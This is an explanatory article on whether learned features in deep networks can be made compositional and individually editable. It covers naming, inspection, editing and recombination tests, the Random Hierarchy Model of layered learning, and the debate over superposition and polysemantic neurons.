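# Whether learned features in deep neural networks can be made compositional and individually addressable

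## What it means for a learned part to be compositional and addressable

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers lay out the steps, but a training procedure sets most of the numbers in them by working through examples. Deep networks arrange these steps in many layers. During training, they learn to represent features, which are properties of the input, such as "red" or "text in German", that the network uses to compute its output.

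In ordinary software, an engineer can change a tax rate by editing the line that sets it. A trained network rarely has an equivalent line. What it learned about German may be spread across thousands of parameters that it also uses for French. Some researchers have tried to separate the parts of a trained network, while others have tried to build networks with separate parts from the start. How far either approach can go is still unknown.

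### Layers, weights and the residual stream

The smallest unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, which in many networks just turns negative sums into zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that operate in parallel, and their activations are the inputs to the next layer.

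Training begins with random weights. The network processes some examples, and backpropagation calculates the gradient, which lists how quickly the error would change as each weight changed. The training algorithm then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This basic procedure does not favour weights that a person could interpret.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token position, the residual stream. Each block of the transformer adds to the stream twice. First, attention brings in information from other positions, so that the numbers at "it" can reflect what "it" refers to. Then the MLP layer processes each position separately through a wide row of neurons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write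 the two updates, leaving out a rescaling step, as:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Because every component adds its output to the same stream, researchers can measure how much each one contributed to a prediction. An MLP neuron has one set of weights that determines what it responds to and another that determines what it adds to the stream when active. The main model in Oskin (2026), *Through the Looking Glass*, is small by current standards. Its stream is 768 numbers wide, and each of its twelve MLP layers has 3,072 neurons.

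A feature can correspond to a single neuron or to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many activations that is present to varying degrees. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions by letting these directions overlap, which is called superposition.

### Hierarchical, compositional, addressable

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) give the standard picture of layered learning for images, in which a network detects edges, then arrangements of edges, then parts of familiar objects, then whole objects. A network is hierarchical in this sense if it computes later features from earlier ones, but that alone does not make its parts compositional or individually addressable. A part is compositional if it keeps its meaning in new combinations. It is individually addressable if someone can locate it, read it and change it alone, with predictable effects.

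Hierarchical features are not necessarily compositional, and compositional features are not necessarily addressable. A toy network that recognises four shapes in four colours and raises an alarm for red squares shows the difference. In every version of the network, early layers detect edges and patches of colour and a later layer combines them, so the network is always hierarchical. The versions differ only in the later layer's code, meaning how it stores the result. The codes below follow *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), which reworks an example from the neuroscience literature.

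A network could represent sixteen colored shapes with four neurons by giving each shape a different on-off pattern, assigned arbitrarily. Each neuron is then active for eight shapes that may have nothing in common, and no neuron represents "red" or "square". Researchers use ablation, which means switching a neuron off, to see what depends on it. Here, ablating a neuron makes each of its eight shapes indistinguishable from another shape. The network detects red squares perfectly well, but it is neither compositional nor addressable.

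If the network instead has sixteen neurons, one for each pair of colour and shape, ablating the red-square neuron silences the alarm and changes nothing else, so red squares are addressable. "Red" is still not addressable, because it is spread across four neurons. What the network learns from red circles also doesn't help it with red squares, so if the training data contained no red squares, the neuron for that pair would not have learned to detect them.

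Eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, give a factored representation, which stores independent properties in separate places. The "red" neuron means the same thing whatever the shape, so a later neuron that responds only when both "red" and "square" are active could in principle detect the first red square the network is given. A compositional code can still be awkward to edit. In one of Olah's variants, green is the joint activity of neurons A and B, and a single neuron takes part in several features. Ablating A therefore affects other features as well as green, though someone who knows the features' directions can still change green alone.

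### Why people want such parts

The practical literature on locating and changing parts inside language models is already large. Zhang and colleagues collect more than 200 papers, whose aims include improving safety, reducing bias, updating knowledge and making training more efficient.

The most obvious use is correcting errors, such as replacing an outdated fact without retraining the model or changing neighbouring facts. Oskin wrote an association missing from the small model into one spare neuron. The target word rose from 578th to first among the model's predictions, while the error on text outside the training set grew by 0.25%.

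Auditors want to know whether a model contains mechanisms for unwanted behaviour, including behaviour that ordinary testing has not triggered. Another aim is reuse, since a skill that a network learned in one setting is more useful if it also works in the next. These aims have different requirements. A repair could succeed on a part that nobody can describe well, whereas an audit needs accurate descriptions but does not require editing the model.

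### Four tests

Four tests separate these demands:

- Naming: a short description predicts when the part is active and when it is silent.
- Inspection: a person can trace what drives the part and what the part affects.
- Local editing: a change to the part has a large intended effect and small off-target effects, meaning changes in behaviour that the edit was not meant to touch.
- Recombination: the part still works in combinations that were absent from training.

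A learned part can seem to pass each of these tests without actually passing it. Its name, for instance, can be too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes an imaginary neuron that is active for pets and is shown two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If we check only the pictures that activate the neuron, "animal" fits them as well as "pet" does. If we check only the pictures that match the name, "dog" gets a perfect score, because both dogs activate the neuron. A better score divides the number of pictures that both match the name and activate the neuron by the number that do either. It gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. Of the 18 scoring methods examined in the paper, five passed two simple checks built on this idea. Showing raters only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, a very common practice,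 failed.

In one popular method of automatically grading feature descriptions, a language model reads a description and a snippet of text with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that in a large public collection of such gradings the marks revealed the answer, because snippets on which the feature was inactive tended to have more of them. A rule that only counted marks, given the number to expect on inactive snippets, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models that had read the descriptions. Chen did not show that published rankings of features are wrong, so the problem may affect only absolute scores. Even so, a high score means little without the score a rule that ignores the description would get on the same items.

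For inspection, Oskin sensibly requires that both what drives a component and what it produces be readable, and that the reading hold up against the model's behaviour. Many studies rely on a weaker test, a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. In the sixteen-neuron network, for example, a probe for "red" would work by simply adding up the four red neurons, yet Olah thinks it wrong to credit such a network with a "red" feature at all.

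So one has to intervene, though an intervention with little effect can make a feature look unimportant when it isn't. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports readable units whose individual ablation changed the model's next-token predictions by a negligible amount. The features mattered, but many units carried each one, and removing a feature meant removing its direction from all of them together. The units were therefore not individually addressable, even though they were readable.

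Local editing has the clearest measurement, from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*. Take the prompt "Paris is in the continent of". Run the model separately on a sentence about Tokyo, and copy the value of the supposed "continent" feature from that run into the Paris run. The model should now answer "Asia". Do the same with "People in Paris speak", and it should still answer "French". The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the Isolate score is the share in which the other attributes stay put. The overall score is the average of the two:

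Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Isolate)

An edit that does nothing would score about one half on such averages. Scores also depend on the strength of the edit, since almost any edit takes effect if it is strong enough and is harmless if it is weak enough. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) divides the change in the target features by the change in all the others, then compares the result with a baseline in which the same number of components are removed at random.

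A learned feature that predicts only one property can still change others when it is used to edit a model. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sentences of known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Most directions predicted just one of the four properties, but when the team steered the model by pushing its activations along a direction while it ran, unrelated properties changed too. On average, the target shifted by between 0.25 and 0.84 times the combined shift in the other properties, depending on the model and the autoencoder. Because the other shifts are added together, this ratio can be below 1 even when the target shifts more than any other single property. The experiment also covered only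 two small models and artificial sentences. Even so, correlations alone no longer seem enough to infer that an edit will affect only its target.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) treat recombination as a requirement on a readout, a simple classifier applied to a network's activations. A readout trained on some combinations of concepts must be right on all of them. For example, photographs of a person on a cat are much rarer than photographs of a cat on a person, but a search for "a person" has to find both. If there are k concepts with n values each, they form n^k combinations, too many for any realistic training set to cover.

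A network can also succeed on new combinations without learning to compose rules. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) re-examined networks trained on many small invented languages to infer the rules of a new one from a few examples. Their transformer answered 95.2 percent of new queries correctly, but most of those queries only put new symbols into familiar structures. When it had to apply two rules in a chain, it got each part right but combined them incorrectly. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) had been more optimistic, partly because of this kind of training, and judged the gap between networks and people to be smaller than ever.

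Compositionality concerns a network's internal representations as well as its behaviour. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, return to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who observed in 1988 that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by the structure of mental representations, whereas most modern benchmarks check outputs. A network could pass them without containing any reusable part for "loves".

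### A definition that ties structure to behaviour

Passing the tests part by part leaves open whether the parts add up to the model. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a definition that starts from the whole. They describe a model by its structure S, a diagram of components and the connections between them, and by its semantics C, the functions that those components compute. A mapping written ⟦·⟧ takes each component to its function. An interpretation then consists of two ways of attaching human-readable explanations: I_S attaches them to the structure, and I_C attaches them to the behaviour. The two must agree:

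I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧

Explaining a component from its place in the diagram must give the same result as working out what it computes and explaining that. Suppose an analyst labels a neuron "red" because it sits among the colour detectors, but it responds to squares of every colour. The two explanations conflict, so the interpretation fails. An analyst who used only behaviour would miss the difference in how the eight-neuron and sixteen-neuron networks work, because the two can give identical answers and would then receive identical explanations.

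Compositional faithfulness requires an explanation to be true of each component and detailed enough that someone with only the explanation could reconstruct what the component computes, within a chosen tolerance. Without the second requirement, "a mathematical function" would be an adequate explanation of every component. Among explanations that meet both requirements, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one that takes the fewest bits to state. Because bits of human understanding are hard to count, they count the bits needed to describe the components and their wiring, then add a term for how hard the components are to interpret.

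The worked example is a small classifier that identifies animals and their colours from 64 input numbers. Written as one block of weights, it takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into an animal path and a colour path that share an intermediate result reduces this to 1,824. The colour path doesn't need the shared result, and removing that connection reduces the total to 1,744 bits without changing the classifier's behaviour. The two mechanisms were already separable, but the diagram had not shown this. The bit counts depend on an arbitrary encoding, and the example doesn't show that the search would succeed in a large language model.

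The definition ties naming to inspection, because a label counts only if it matches what the component computes and where it sits. It also requires the labelled parts to compose into the whole. It guarantees less about local editing, because faithfulness depends on the data used to measure it. An explanation that fits ordinary inputs may fail once an editor intervenes, unless the measurement includes interventions. It may also fail on unseen combinations. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, whose *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) supplied much of the framework, stress that a model with an explicit diagram can still consist of pieces that mean nothing to a person. A rival proposal, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), defines an interpretable model by properties that must stay fixed under certain transformations. Gauderis and colleagues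 object that networks trained without those constraints may not satisfy them. Their own definition instead places such networks on a scale from models with a short and complete explanation to models with none.

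## What deep networks gain by learning features in layers

Image classifiers gave researchers some of their first detailed views of layered features. One technique adjusts an image until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, reproduces such images for GoogLeNet, a classifier from 2015, and they grow more complex and abstract from layer to layer. In *Zoom In*, Olah et al. (2020) traced the wiring of a car detector in the same network. The car neuron draws on neurons in the previous layer that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite the car neuron near the top of its field of view and inhibit it near the bottom, while wheels do the reverse. In the next layer, the car feature appears in several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

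Studying one neuron closely doesn't explain why training produces such arrangements or how much a network gains from them. Photographs are poorly suited to answering these questions because nobody has a complete list of their parts. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces artificial data whose parts are known exactly.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

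The Random Hierarchy Model generates classification data from nested parts. Petrini gives the example of a dog, which has a head and limbs. The head has eyes, a nose and a mouth, and these consist of simple textures and edges. Each part can also look different from one dog to the next and still be the same part. The model keeps this nesting and variation and leaves out nearly everything else about images.

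The generator starts with a class label and applies rules through L levels. The first rule replaces the label with an ordered group of s symbols, called a tuple. At each later level, rules replace every symbol with another tuple of s symbols. The network receives only the final string of s^L symbols. Every symbol has m alternative tuples, called synonyms, and the generator picks one at random each time. The rules are also drawn at random, but then stay fixed. No two symbols share a tuple, so the input always determines the label.

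Take s = 2, L = 3, eight classes, eight synonyms per symbol and a vocabulary of eight symbols at each level. A hidden symbol "a" might become the pair (3, 5), the pair (7, 2) or one of six others. Replacing (3, 5) with (7, 2) changes the input, but the hidden symbol is still "a" and the label is the same. On the way from the label to a string of eight symbols, the generator chooses among eight options seven times: once for the label, twice at the next level and four times at the last. Each class therefore has 8^7 inputs, and the eight classes together have 8^8, or about 16.8 million. In general, with n_c classes and inputs of length d = s^L, the number of possible inputs is:

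P_max = n_c m^((d − 1)/(s − 1))

A learner that recognises synonyms can avoid most of this variety. If it knows that (3, 5) and (7, 2) both mean "a", it can replace each pair in the input with one symbol, leaving four symbols instead of eight. Repeating this twice more gives the label. The learner has to sort only 64 pairs at each of the three levels.

### How layers come to treat synonyms alike

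The training data don't label the hidden symbols, but a network can find them from how often each pair appears in each class. Because the rules are random, the pair (3, 5) in the first position will be somewhat more common in some classes than in others. Its synonyms have exactly the same class frequencies, since the generator samples among them independently of the label. Pairs that belong to other hidden symbols almost always have different frequencies.

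To find out whether trained networks use this, Cagnetta, Petrini and their co-authors swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed:

S_{k,l} = ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(P_l x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²⟩

Here f_k(x) denotes the activations of layer k on input x, P_l x is the same input with each tuple at level l replaced by a random synonym, and y is an unrelated input. The angle brackets denote averages. A score of 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the layer's activations as much as switching to an unrelated input would, and 0 means that the swap doesn't change them.

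The team trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of the input, and gave them one more layer than the data had levels. In the worked case, the second layer and all later ones became insensitive to swaps at the lowest level. Insensitivity to swaps one level up began at the third layer, and so on. It starts at the second layer rather than the first because a single linear step generally can't give all synonyms the same result. The networks became insensitive to swaps at every level at about the same training-set size, which was also where the test error dropped.

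### The number of examples

Cagnetta and colleagues counted a task as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error from random guessing. The smallest training set that achieved this followed a simple law:

P* = n_c m^L

For the worked case this gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. The law comes from comparing signal with noise. Among P training examples, a given pair appears in a given position and class about P/512 times, because there are eight classes and 64 pairs. Counts fluctuate by roughly their square root, so the relative noise is √(512/P). The signal is the real difference between classes. Three choices among eight options lead from a label to a given pair position, giving 512 routes to 64 pairs, or about eight per pair. This number varies randomly by about √8, or 35 percent. The noise falls to the same 35 percent when P reaches 4,096.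 This estimate is exact only for large numbers of classes and synonyms, but the experiments agreed with it well.

With eight classes, eight synonyms and pairs throughout, each further level multiplies the deep network's requirement by eight, while the number of possible inputs is squared:

| Levels (L) | Input length | Examples by the law P* | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
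| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | about 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | about 281 trillion |

Shallow networks did far worse. Two-layer networks needed a training set proportional to the total number of possible inputs just to reduce their error to 70 percent of chance. The team measured this only for L = 2, so applying it to the worked case is an extrapolation. If the proportion holds there, a two-layer network would need a sizeable share of the 16.8 million inputs.

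Deep networks lost the advantage when trained in the lazy regime, where they don't learn features, even when their layers matched the levels of the data. Removing the correlations between low-level tuples and labels also kept deep networks close to chance, even after training on more than 90 percent of all possible inputs, particularly with vocabularies of more than two symbols. So the gain depends on hierarchical data in which each hidden part also correlates with the labels, and without those correlations even a perfectly hierarchical task could be unlearnable in practice.

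The law was at first an experimental finding supported by a heuristic argument. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, have since proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the model from roughly m^L examples. Their network is more artificial than an ordinary one, with patches that match the tuples of the data. Gradient descent trains it one layer at a time, using only the first patch at each level. The proof shows that efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't cover the standard practice of training all layers at once.

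As a rough check against real images, Cagnetta and colleagues applied the law to CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and between five and fifteen synonyms, they estimated that learning it would take 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak support for the law because they had to guess both numbers.

### From labels to language

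Language models learn without class labels, so they have to infer hidden symbols from correlations between tokens. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, trained networks to predict the last token of a string from the Random Hierarchy Model. (The worked case above would not suit this task, because its rules allow every string of eight symbols equally often, so the earlier tokens give no information about the last one.) Tokens that share a parent symbol are strongly correlated, and the correlation weakens as their closest shared ancestor gets higher in the tree. A small training set reveals only the strongest correlations, so the network can use only the nearest tokens. With more data it can use a longer context and reconstruct deeper hidden symbols, and its error falls in steps. Each extra level multiplies the data required by m².

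In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) found that this factor is indeed m² per level for transformers, but only m for convolutional networks. With four synonyms and hidden symbols three levels up, the difference is sixteenfold. They attribute it to weight sharing, which lets a convolutional network that has learned a synonym in one position recognise it everywhere. Networks with the same local connections but separate weights for each position initially kept pace with the convolutional networks, then slowed to the transformers' pace.

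The same team refined the swapping test into two versions. One replaced a hidden symbol along with everything below it, and the other kept the symbol and redrew only the rule that expands it. As training went on, the transformer's last layer began to respond to deeper and deeper hidden symbols. At each stage it also responded to redrawn rules, but this response soon largely disappeared. By the end of training, the layer represented which hidden symbol was present and responded little to which rule had expanded it.

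Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, can also learn the hierarchy's rules from a tiny sample. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that 20,000 training strings were enough for generalisation in a version of the hierarchy with about 6.44 billion valid strings.

Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, asked whether predicting tokens is a good way to learn a hierarchy. Every unresolved rule on the path between two symbols in the tree multiplies by m the data needed to detect their correlation. A high-level symbol is many rules away from any token, so token prediction needs about v m^(L+1) examples, where v is the vocabulary size and L is the number of levels. A network that predicts its own internal representations can instead relate symbols at the same level, which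 are always three rules apart, so it needs only about v m³ examples at any depth. With m = 8 and four levels, that is 64 times fewer examples.

Korchinski and colleagues proved this for a clustering algorithm and then tested data2vec, an existing method. In data2vec, a network receives a partly masked input and predicts the activations that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the full input. The amount of data data2vec needed grew as m to the power 2.8, close to the predicted 3, while transformers of the same size trained to fill in masked tokens followed the steeper law. Synonyms also moved closer together in data2vec's activations at the predicted amount of data. It is not yet known whether real text would show a similar reduction, and Korchinski and colleagues propose a direct comparison.

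### Tests on real text

Real text has no known tree of hidden symbols, so researchers test the theory's consequences instead. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted how quickly a language model's error falls as its training set grows. They needed two measurements. The exponent γ describes how fast the uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer, and β describes how fast correlations between tokens weaken with distance. The part of the error that more data can remove should then shrink with the number of training tokens P as:

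P^(−γ/(2β))

The predicted exponent was 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and 0.141 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Doubling the data should therefore remove about 12 percent of the reducible error on TinyStories and 9 percent on WikiText. Models trained from scratch matched both predictions, with no parameter adjusted to fit their learning curves.

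This supports the idea that more data mainly lets a model use more distant context. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside the model, because the derivation doesn't assume a hidden tree. The experiments also reached only a few tens of tokens of useful context, far short of the range of current commercial models.

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a transformer on strings of 32 tokens from a five-level Random Hierarchy Model and tried to write its activations as a sum of directions, one for each value of each hidden symbol. The first two layers matched the first two levels of the hierarchy cleanly. From the third layer on, the match was looser, and some symbols appeared a layer early. A high-level symbol governs a long stretch of the string, so its direction stayed present over many positions.

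To check for this in ordinary language models, they took features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from five open models, including Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, and counted how many consecutive tokens each feature stayed active for. These runs generally got longer with depth, though they levelled off or shortened slightly in the last quarter of the layers. Shuffling the tokens' positions removed most of the trend, so the trend wasn't simply due to deeper features being active more often.

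The result fits the theory, but persistence is an imperfect measure of abstraction. A feature for "text in German" could stay active through a whole document without being built from many levels of parts. Cagnetta and Acevedo also ablated persistent features, which reduced the similarity between activations at different positions, but they did not measure how the ablations affected the models' predictions.

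### What the theory leaves open

The Random Hierarchy Model is much more regular than language. Korchinski and colleagues list its main simplifications: every string has the same tree, no rule can apply to its own output, and no tuple is ambiguous. In English, sentences vary in structure, a clause can contain another clause, and a word like "bank" has several meanings. A network that handles such data may need features that depend on context in ways the model never requires.

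Even within the model, recombination has been only partly tested. After training on 4,096 examples, the network in the worked case correctly classifies most test inputs, nearly all of which are new combinations. But the test inputs come from the same random process as the training inputs, so the network has usually trained on each low-level pair many times in every position. A harder test would withhold certain combinations of hidden symbols from training.

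The evidence on where the abstractions are is even weaker. The synonym measurements compare the activations of whole layers using only distances, so rotating a layer's activations would leave every score unchanged. Such a rotation could turn a code with one neuron per hidden symbol into one in which each neuron mixes many symbols.

The proof by Ren and colleagues gives an example of a network that represents symbols without a separate unit for each one. Each trained layer turns a tuple into an estimate of each class label's probability given that tuple. In the worked example, the hidden symbol "a" would be a pattern of eight numbers, one for each class. Synonyms get nearly the same pattern, which is all the next layer needs. Ren and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a network to find a separate unit for each hidden symbol when it never sees those symbols in training.

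Cagnetta and Acevedo's transformer looks more promising for editing, because many of its hidden symbols have their own directions. But a high-level symbol is present at many positions. Changing it at one position would probably leave copies of the old value at the others, which later layers could still use.

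## How many concepts a single neuron carries

The synonym experiments don't show whether a network gives each hidden symbol its own neuron or mixes many symbols in every neuron. The difference matters for editing the network. Neurons are the natural place to look first because finding them doesn't require training a second model.

Researchers have often found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For several years the leading explanation was superposition, in which features outnumber neurons and their directions overlap, so most neurons take part in many features. In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are much less polysemantic than this explanation implies. Others have replied with their own measurements and objections, and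 the dispute is still open.

### Two features in one number

Superposition is easiest to understand in the small networks that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built to demonstrate it. The input x is a list of features. Each one is usually zero, meaning absent, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

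h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights in which each column is one feature's direction in h. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, so the same weights store and retrieve each feature. The bias b is a constant for each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

The smallest interesting case has two features and only one number to store them in. The network could keep one feature and give up on the other. But it could also set W to [1, −1] and b to zero, which gives:

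h = x₁ − x₂

x₁′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

x₂′ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If only the first feature is present, with value 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If only the second is present, with value 0.5, then h is −0.5 and the outputs are 0 and 0.5. Both results are exactly right. If both features are present with these values, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so the network underestimates the first feature and misses the second. If each feature independently occurs in 5% of inputs, both occur together in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so the network can store two features in one number and give wrong outputs for only 0.25% of inputs.

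Sharing gives a lower error than keeping only one feature if the features are rare enough. Let p be the probability that a feature is present, and suppose both features are equally important. Sharing has an average error of p²/3, while keeping one feature and always guessing the average value of the other has an error of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 5% these are about 0.0008 and 0.016, so the error from sharing is about 19 times smaller. If both features are always present, it is four times larger. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, they are equal at 16%. Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of sudden switch in trained networks and compare it to a phase change in physics. A small change in rarity or importance moves a feature from having its own dimension to sharing one, or from being ignored to being stored.

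The ReLU is essential because without it, the first output would be −x₂ instead of 0 whenever only the second feature was present. A purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

With more dimensions, the arrangements become more elaborate. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs like the pair above. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Large networks can fit in far more extra features, because a space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature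 has its own neuron, though they thought it very unclear how much of the toy model would carry over.

The toy model's h is not a layer of neurons in the usual sense, because no activation function acts on it, and this mattered in the later dispute. When a layer applies an activation function to each of its numbers separately, features have some reason to line up with those individual numbers. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. MLP neurons have one, but the residual stream does not, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Superposition can therefore occur in the stream even though it has no neurons that could be polysemantic.

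Early evidence from language models was mixed. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features, using probes that could read only a few neurons at a time, sometimes just one. In the early layers, they found neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. No single neuron picked out "social security", but a small group of them together did, as superposition predicts. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to respond to just one subject, such as Python code. They wrote "seemingly" because proving that a neuron responds to only one thing means ruling out everything else.

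### A second look at the founding examples

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, which had presented the car feature in GoogLeNet's dog neurons as an example of superposition. Under that interpretation, the network stored the car feature among neurons unrelated to cars, and later layers recovered it from their combination. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the later layers reads that combination.

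The journalist 高 (2026) summarises the new interpretations in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. The supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Both dogs and cars can fit this description, and later layers use the information for both classes. The cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Fox faces, jets of flame and the pointed fronts of cars activate it, while wheels, balls and round faces push its activation in the opposite direction.

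Cammarata blames the mistake partly on the standard tool, the artificially optimised images described earlier. GoogLeNet's training set contains so many cats and dogs that optimisation tends to add fur and whiskers whatever the neuron detects. Cammarata's team kept the optimisation closer to the activations that real photographs produce, looked at what suppresses each neuron as well as what excites it, and used ablations to check the dog circuit.

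This is a serious problem for the old argument, because the car circuit was the only one that *Zoom In* offered as evidence for superposition, and Cammarata knows of no second published example. Under the new reading, "V shape" may be a good name for the neuron, but using that neuron to change how the network handles cars would still affect foxes too.

Cammarata proposes that recursive generalization explains most of the remaining polysemantic neurons. In this account, a neuron starts with one narrow trigger and gains others during training. Each new trigger is a reasonable extension of something the neuron already detects, but the first and last can look unrelated. One language-model neuron began by responding to the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

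This appealing explanation needs evidence about the order in which a neuron acquired its responses, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything to anything. In 高's illustration, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers ends up responding to broccoli by way of the things found in flower fields. Cammarata reports watching neurons grow over training and seeing this pattern everywhere. Predicting a neuron's next offshoot before it appears would be a stronger test. Even a neuron with a sensible history can be hard to use, because switching off the "iy" neuron changes all of its offshoots, whether or not there was a good reason for each one.

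Cammarata's team also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons. According to 高, they cut one layer of GoogLeNet from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, but they represented broader concepts. One neuron for curves and rings, for instance, replaced ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a different angle. On the usual account of superposition, each of the ten should have become an arbitrary mixture, because so few neurons had so much to represent.

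The experiment doesn't clearly contradict the toy model. The toy model's features are independent, so a network with limited space has no related features to merge and can only pack unrelated ones together. Curves at neighbouring angles are closely related, so merging them loses little. The experiment is good evidence that a network merges related features first when it can, but weaker evidence about what happens to thousands of rare, unrelated facts in a language model, where superposition should be most useful.

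Early researchers could interpret almost no neurons in GoogLeNet's last layer. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable. A single neuron responds to many kinds of car in the small versions, while separate neurons respond to specific cars in the large ones.

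### What activates a neuron

The reported share of interpretable neurons in language models has risen sharply in three years. Cammarata reports that an automated project at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. In another 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

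A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In most current language models, a neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, one of which acts as a gate, and multiplies them, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts the two poles separately because they often occur on different kinds of text.

This choice favours the conclusion more than it might seem to, because a neuron with two clean poles can still carry two unrelated concepts. In the smallest toy model, h is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is. Each pole represents one feature, so the textbook case of superposition would count as perfectly clean by this measure. The sign distinguishes the two concepts, which may be enough for someone reading the neuron, but ablating the neuron removes both.

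Cammarata treats the 90% figure as a rough indication, and it depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its responses looked unrelated but came just before the word "boat". The automated tool missed this because it only looked at the preceding text. Among strong activations in a few small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

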